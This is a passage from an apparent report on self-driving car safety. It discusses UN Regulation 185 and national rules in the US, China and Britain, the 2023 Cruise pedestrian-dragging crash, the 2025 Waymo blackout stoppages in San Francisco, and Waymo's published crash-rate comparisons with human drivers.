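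Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The formal notice to member countries, dated 30 July, gives them six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation takes effect when that period ends in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

Both texts follow the safety case approach. In Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, the main duties are to:

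- run a safety management system, with regular audits, for the vehicle's whole life
- define the operational design domain, including weather and lighting
- support the safety case with simulation, track tests and tests on real roads
- record data, monitor vehicles in use and report safety-relevant events.

The draft's performance requirements are qualitative, and Sidley points out that it sets no objective, quantitative ones. For example, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and it must detect the objects relevant to its task. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a supplier's summary, gives the overall goal as safety at least equivalent to that of a competent human driver. As under PAS 8800, a manufacturer therefore has to decide how far away its car must detect a pedestrian at dusk, but under the draft an authority can challenge the decision and demand more tests.

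The rules are equally unspecific about fallbacks. If a car relies on a person to take over and that person does not respond, the car must reach a "mitigated risk condition" (this report's "minimal risk condition") by itself. The rules do not specify how it should do so or where it should end up. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance in which the car stops and applies the parking brake. Possible stopping places include its current lane, the hard shoulder and the nearest parking space. These differ greatly in risk, but a rule that named one of them would be wrong on some roads.

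The UN plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes them as the start of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

### National rules in the United States, China and Britain

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal government can order a recall if one proves unsafe. By law, federal safety standards must be specific and objective, which fits poorly with a safety case. Sidley therefore thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text, even though US officials helped to write it. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, has examined how 81 existing standards could apply to automated vehicles, many of which don't need a steering wheel or mirrors.

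For now, US states decide whether driverless cars may operate. In California, one agency issues permits for driverless vehicles and another regulates passenger services. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would replace the state rules with a federal framework.

China is writing a national regulation based on the UN draft. Its representative told GRVA that the Chinese text would add more detailed provisions, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The government has kept early approvals narrow. In December 2025, it allowed two car models to drive themselves on specified roads with a person ready to take over, one at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and the other at up to 80 km/h in Beijing.

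Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is also harder to measure, because crash statistics do not separate out careful drivers. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for it. The government plans to bring the full system into operation in 2027.

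### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that it then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over with the woman still underneath. It dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) and injured her severely.

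Exponent, an engineering consultancy, investigated the causes. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the system failed to locate the woman, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and miscalculated the car's own position. Without these errors, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

Cruise hired both Exponent and the law firm that reviewed the company's dealings with regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that the law firm's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Exponent's technical findings are easier to trust because they are so unfavourable to Cruise, which paid for them.

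The car pulled over using the same perception system that had just failed to track a person at close range. Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor side impact because it clears the lane. However, staying still unnecessarily would only have blocked a lane for a while, whereas moving with someone underneath could have killed her. A car that has just hit something should therefore stay put until a person or an independent sensor confirms that the space around and beneath it is clear.

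Cruise made this change in November 2023, when it recalled 950 cars to update their software so that they would remain stationary after a similar crash. It estimated in the recall notice that, without the update, such an event could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. GM stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, so the new behaviour never had a long trial in driverless service.

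The case also shows a weakness in rules that rely on companies to report incidents. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. According to Cruise, one of the state's reasons was that the company did not disclose, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had dragged the woman.

### The Waymo stoppages of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. As the blackout spread, these requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road.

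*SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, gives a similar figure but describes it as the number of cars, which was probably lower because the same car could stop several times.

SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

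Such a system can fail quickly when requests exceed its capacity. If 20 remote workers each handle one request a minute, they can handle 1,200 an hour, so they keep up with 1,000. At 1,500 an hour, the queue grows by 300 an hour, and after two hours a new request waits half an hour behind 600 others. One power cut caused all the cars to ask for help at once, so their failures were not independent. Shared failures also undermine voting among similar networks, as in the insulin pump.

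Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University and the main author of UL 4600, told Fortune (2025) that this was a failure of operational management, not of software. That seems mostly right, although the software also had no good response to a long wait. A car that has waited two minutes for an answer could, for example, leave the junction and park. Stanford CIS adds that some of the taxis blocked one another, which is hard to resolve when the system treats each vehicle separately.

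A single car waiting for advice on a quiet street poses little risk. When hundreds of cars wait during an emergency, the main danger is to people nowhere near them, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance. Operators therefore have to assess a minimal risk condition for the whole fleet as well as for one vehicle.

Waymo suspended the service that evening and sent its cars to park. It has since given the cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions with fewer checks. It also told the city that it had increased training for hotline staff and begun to prioritise urgent problems. Fewer checks should mean fewer blocked roads, but Waymo introduced the checks as a precaution, so removing some could increase the risk of a collision. Outsiders can't easily judge whether Waymo has enough remote staff, because it declined to tell the city how many it has per car.

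The new UN rules might not reveal similar cases. SAE International, an engineering association, pointed out during the drafting that manufacturers would not have to report a car that reached its mitigated risk condition but stopped in an unsafe place. They also would not have to report conflicts with other road users on the way there, according to GlobalAutoRegs. These gaps concern one category of report. Manufacturers would presumably have to report an injury like the one in the Cruise case as a collision, but they might not have to report a taxi that stops in front of a fire station.

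### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Waymo publishes the most detailed safety data of any driverless fleet. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, covers the fleet's driving without a human at the wheel up to January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires, and estimated human crash rates from police records and traffic volumes in the same cities. They adjusted those rates for where in each city the taxis drove and for injuries not reported to the police.

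| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 82% |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at a junction | 96% |
| Suspected serious injury or death, all types | 85% |

Insurance claims offer a partial check because they do not depend on police records. Over 25.3 million miles, Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found nine property damage claims, compared with about 78 expected from human drivers, and two injury claims, compared with about 26.

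The reductions are so large that errors in the adjustments are unlikely to explain them all. If human drivers' true rate of pedestrian injuries were only half the estimate, the reduction would still be 84%. But the studies cover the places and conditions where Waymo chose to operate, so the results may not hold in snow, on country roads, or for another company's cars.

Deaths are too rare for firm conclusions at these distances. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule used earlier for rare failures, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, or about 400 million miles if it had one fatal crash. Waymo had passed 100 million miles by December 2025.

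A low average crash rate can also hide a rare but serious fault. In April 2023, Cruise reported 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over its first million driverless miles. At the rate given in Cruise's recall notice, the fault behind the dragging would have had at most a one in ten chance of appearing in that distance. The blackout also barely affects crash rates, which don't include delays to ambulances.

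None of these figures show which standard, if any, made the cars safer. Waymo's cars combine several kinds of sensor with detailed maps, cautious driving and remote staff, and they avoid the risks of drunk or tired drivers. The company also applies many safety practices at once, some of them overlapping. Researchers could isolate the effect of ISO 21448, for example, only by comparing otherwise similar fleets developed with and without it, and no such comparison exists. It would be more practical for developers to record which analysis first revealed each hazard and what they changed as a result, though companies rarely publish such records. If a team found the dusk problem through ISO 21448 and then halved the miss rate, that standard would deserve some of the credit.
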